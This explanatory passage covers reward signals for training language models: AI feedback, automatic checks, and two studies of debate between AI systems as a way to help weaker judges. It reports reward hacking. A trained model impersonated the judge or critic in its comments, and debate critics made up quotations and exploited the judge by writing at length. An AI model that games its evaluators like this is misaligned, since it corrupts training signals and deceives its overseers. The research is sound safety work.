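Shapira and colleagues also say their analysis supports using feedback that doesn't come from people, which they argue avoids inheriting raters' biases. The simplest form is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model judges the answers. Some human influence remains, because the judge learned from human writing, including its misconceptions. In Jha's study, three AI judges agreed with crowd-workers more often than with experts. Developers also give judges written instructions or marking schemes, which can contain errors. If a scheme for nutrition questions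 awarded a point for saying doctors devised the keto diet for weight loss, it would reinforce that error more consistently than any group of raters would.

Automatically checkable rewards do not depend on a human judge. A program can compare a final answer with an answer key, run tests on code or check a formal proof. If the check is right, a wrong answer earns no reward, however fluently it is defended. But people still write the keys and choose the tests, and tests that are too easy can make wrong programs harder for people to catch, as they did in Wen and colleagues' study. A correct answer based on bad reasoning can also match the key.

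The larger limit is that automatic checks exist for subjects such as mathematics and programming, but mostly not for others, such as the history of diets. An assistant trained only on checkable questions would have to learn from them to be accurate on the rest, which is again easy-to-hard generalisation, this time between subjects.

### Debate as a reward signal

Where no automatic check exists, a second AI system could help an AI judge by criticising the answer. This is a form of debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested whether debate gives a weaker judge more accurate labels than consultancy, in which a strong model solves a problem and argues for its solution. Debate adds a critic that says whether it agrees and why. The test used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles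 from ARC-AGI-2, for which the judge's verdicts could be checked against the correct answers.

The judges' scores are macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising correct answers with a score for recognising wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The table gives the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate.

| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
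|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two smallest changes could easily be due to chance, and the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, the rate at which judges approved wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct ones about as often as before. This kind of improvement is useful against sycophancy because approving a convincing falsehood is the error that training amplifies. Further rounds of argument gave no benefit beyond that of the critic's opening statement.

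Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs of models that didn't benefit, judges checked the answer much less often after seeing the critic's claims, and simply summarised them. The researchers call this explanation a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. They didn't train any model on the resulting labels.

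In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. In the baseline, it read a solution and decided whether the answer was correct. In debate, the model being trained also played a critic, whose reward rose when the judge rejected the solution. A third version trained directly on the correct answers, which the researchers otherwise used only to measure progress.

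In the baseline, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, which is what critics of RLHF fear. The model learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included them. With debate, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the model kept most of its gains.

Peak accuracy was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for training on correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two, though it gained only about two points. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

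They also showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, as RLHF does with people. The model learned to exploit this judge faster than it learned to exploit the baseline's, because the judge chose partly for reasons other than correctness. When they weakened the judge by cutting its reasoning short, adding a rebuttal after the critic's turn helped, although Elasky's group had found no benefit from rebuttals without training.

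Training did not make the critics honest. The researchers instructed some critics to confirm correct solutions, but these critics learned to find fault instead because they were rewarded for winning. Against the weakened judge, critics made up quotations. In early trials without a word limit, they won almost every time by writing at length, and the main experiments worked only after the researchers capped critiques at 150 words or fewer. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

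They also trained critics separately, using the correct answers. These critics soon learned to recognise wrong solutions, but were slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. That is a bad sign for claims that most people, and perhaps the judge, initially get wrong.

Both studies used problems in which the judge could check an objection by working through it. A critic can point to a line of algebra that doesn't follow, or to an input that makes a program fail. In a debate about veins, a critic could say that oxygen-poor blood is dark red, but the judge couldn't confirm this from either answer. It would have to rely on what it had learned from human writing, or on a source that someone had chosen for it. If the critic had learned the same misconception, it might not object.
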